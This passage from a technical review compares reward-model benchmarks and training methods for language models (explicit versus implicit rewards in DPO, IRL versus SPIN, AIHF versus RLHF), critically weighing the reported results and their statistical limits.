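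The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only nine reward models. The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77 for PPE, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of measures and categories. In the table above, accuracy on checkable tasks has a correlation of about 0.6 with the Arena score, but only 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B. Some of the researchers had helped build the Athene models, though the blind votes limit how much this could have affected the results.

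The negative correlation with RewardBench may be largely a selection effect. All nine reward models scored high on it, so the differences between them were small and could easily reflect noise or tuning to the benchmark. For 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves and used in RLHF, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.97 with RewardBench 2 and 0.94 with PPE's human votes. If PPE predicts training results, RewardBench should predict them almost as well for that group. RewardBench may still separate weak reward models from good ones, even if it can't rank the best.

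A more recent benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), tests whether reward models can judge responses by individual users' preferences. It claims to correlate significantly better than other benchmarks with the quality of responses from both best-of-N sampling and PPO. It also criticises earlier studies for judging policies by generic standards instead of tailored criteria. The criticism is fair, but a high correlation is partly to be expected if a benchmark and the final evaluation share the same criteria. A developer with different criteria can't assume the correlation will hold.

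### Explicit and implicit rewards as labellers

Lin and colleagues tested a DPO model's implicit reward, which was not among the nine reward models in the Arena experiment. Using Gemma-2B, they compared it with an explicit reward as a labeller in iterative DPO. They trained an explicit reward and a DPO policy on UltraFeedback, then started both runs, one for each reward, from that DPO policy. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt in a new set, the reward scored them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

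They measured the results on AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4. The percentages are win rates adjusted for response length:

| Labeller | Starting policy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Iterating with the explicit reward raised the win rate by 3.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the implicit reward. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2B scored 5.88 before DPO, so the initial DPO training on UltraFeedback contributed more than iterating with either reward. Almost all of the gain from iteration came in the first round.

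This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether the choice between these two rewards affects the policy, because the preference data, starting policy and training algorithm were all the same. Gemma-2B's explicit reward was 2.7 points more accurate than its implicit reward on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and 3.6 points more accurate on other datasets. This advantage in accuracy was modest, but the policy trained with the explicit reward improved more than three times as much as the one trained with the implicit reward.

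Accuracy may not be the whole reason. The implicit reward came from the same DPO model that wrote the first round of responses. It scores a response highly if DPO training has already made that response more likely, so labelling with it partly repeats the previous training step, including its mistakes. An explicit reward model is a separate network, so some of its mistakes are different. Labelling with the implicit reward of a separately trained DPO model would show how much this matters.

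The paper gives no error bars for this test. If the two policies' results were independent, the choice of instructions alone would give the 2.7-point gap a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The true figure is probably lower, because both policies answered the same instructions. GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback, so policies score higher for agreeing with the model that produced the training labels. The result favours the explicit reward, but the test used only one small policy model, so it doesn't establish how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

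### IRL and SPIN

Comparisons between complete methods are harder to interpret because they usually change the reward and the training algorithm together. Zeng and colleagues cite a test by Xu and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged policies trained on HH-RLHF. PPO won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO used an explicit reward and also sampled new responses during training, so its lead could come from either.

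The same problem affects the comparison of IRL and SPIN, since IRL optimises the policy against a separate reward and SPIN trains it directly with a DPO-style loss. Zeng and colleagues started both from an SFT version of Mistral 7B and tested the policies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with scores out of ten:

| Policy | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
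| SPIN, round 1 | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, round 1 | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| IRL, round 2 | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

After one round, IRL leads by only 0.17 points, and SPIN is slightly ahead on the first turn. The large gap appears in the second round, when SPIN falls far below the SFT model. A slightly less accurate reward seems unlikely to cause such a large drop, so a training failure is the more likely explanation. A developer would notice the drop and keep SPIN's first-round policy, so it is more useful to compare that policy's 6.16 with IRL's 6.60. The difference still favours IRL, but the survey reports no error bars, and 80 questions is a small sample.

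### AIHF against RLHF and DPO

Li and colleagues compared AIHF with an RLHF baseline on Pythia-1B policies. Both methods used a separate reward model based on Pythia-1.4B. The demonstrations were 10,000 chosen responses from Anthropic-HH, and another reward model, trained by a different group, scored the final policies. The table gives its average scores over three trials:

| Method | 5,000 preference pairs | 10,000 preference pairs |
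|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SPIN | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Direct AIHF (DPO plus an SFT term) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF's lead over RLHF is well above the variation between trials, which was at most 0.16 for either method. The lead shrinks from 0.46 to 0.29 when the number of preference pairs doubles, as expected if demonstrations help most when preferences are scarce. Since both methods use an explicit reward, this is better evidence for learning the reward from demonstrations as well as preferences than a comparison with DPO would be. However, AIHF also keeps updating its reward on new samples from the policy. Experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest that training the reward on such samples can help by itself, because it increases the variance and accuracy of the reward on the policy's responses. A version of RLHF that collected preference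 labels on new samples would be a fairer baseline. The scores also come from a reward model rather than people, so a policy could score higher by exploiting that model's errors.

For the 7-billion-parameter policies, Li and colleagues used the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their "RLHF" row is the DPO model zephyr-7b-beta, so the experiment contains no PPO baseline. The other rows allow a rough separation of what each part of AIHF contributes:

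| Method | Demonstrations in the loss | New samples from the policy | Separate reward model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | No | 63.19 |
| Direct AIHF | Yes | No | No | 64.29 |
| Self-Play AIHF | Yes | Yes | No | 64.50 |
| AIHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | 64.75 |

AIHF beats DPO by 1.6 points, but Direct AIHF, which has no separate reward model, beats it by 1.1. The explicit reward seems to add very little here, unlike in the Pythia experiment, although the two experiments also use different tests. The leaderboard mostly measures knowledge and reasoning, not whether people like the answers.

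Even the 1.1-point gain may not come from the demonstrations. Li and colleagues got it with a weight of 0.0001 on the SFT term, the best of three values on the same leaderboard. With a weight of 0.01, the average was 63.46, only 0.3 above DPO. If β is 0.1 and DPO gives two responses equal implicit rewards, its gradient puts a weight of 0.05 on the chosen response's log-probability, which is 500 times the best weight on the demonstrations. A term that small should barely change the policy, so the gain could partly reflect chance or some other difference between the runs. The gain is also concentrated in TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Direct AIHF leads DPO by 6.9 points on that test, but the two are almost level on the other five tests together.

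AIHF's reward model scored 7.5 points higher than the Bradley-Terry one in RewardBench's Reasoning section, but this brought no clear benefit to the policy in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AIHF policy scored 40.6%, compared with 39.9% for the starting model and 39.2% for DPO. Self-Play AIHF, which has no separate reward model, scored highest of the methods with demonstrations, at 44.2%. The comparison is only a small check, because GSM8K is one test and RewardBench's Reasoning section also includes code.

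Li and colleagues trained AIHF's 7-billion-parameter policy with online DPO, using the AIHF reward model to label the policy's new responses. Repeating this with the Bradley-Terry reward model as the labeller would have changed only the reward. They had trained that reward model for their RewardBench comparison, but they report no policy trained with it.
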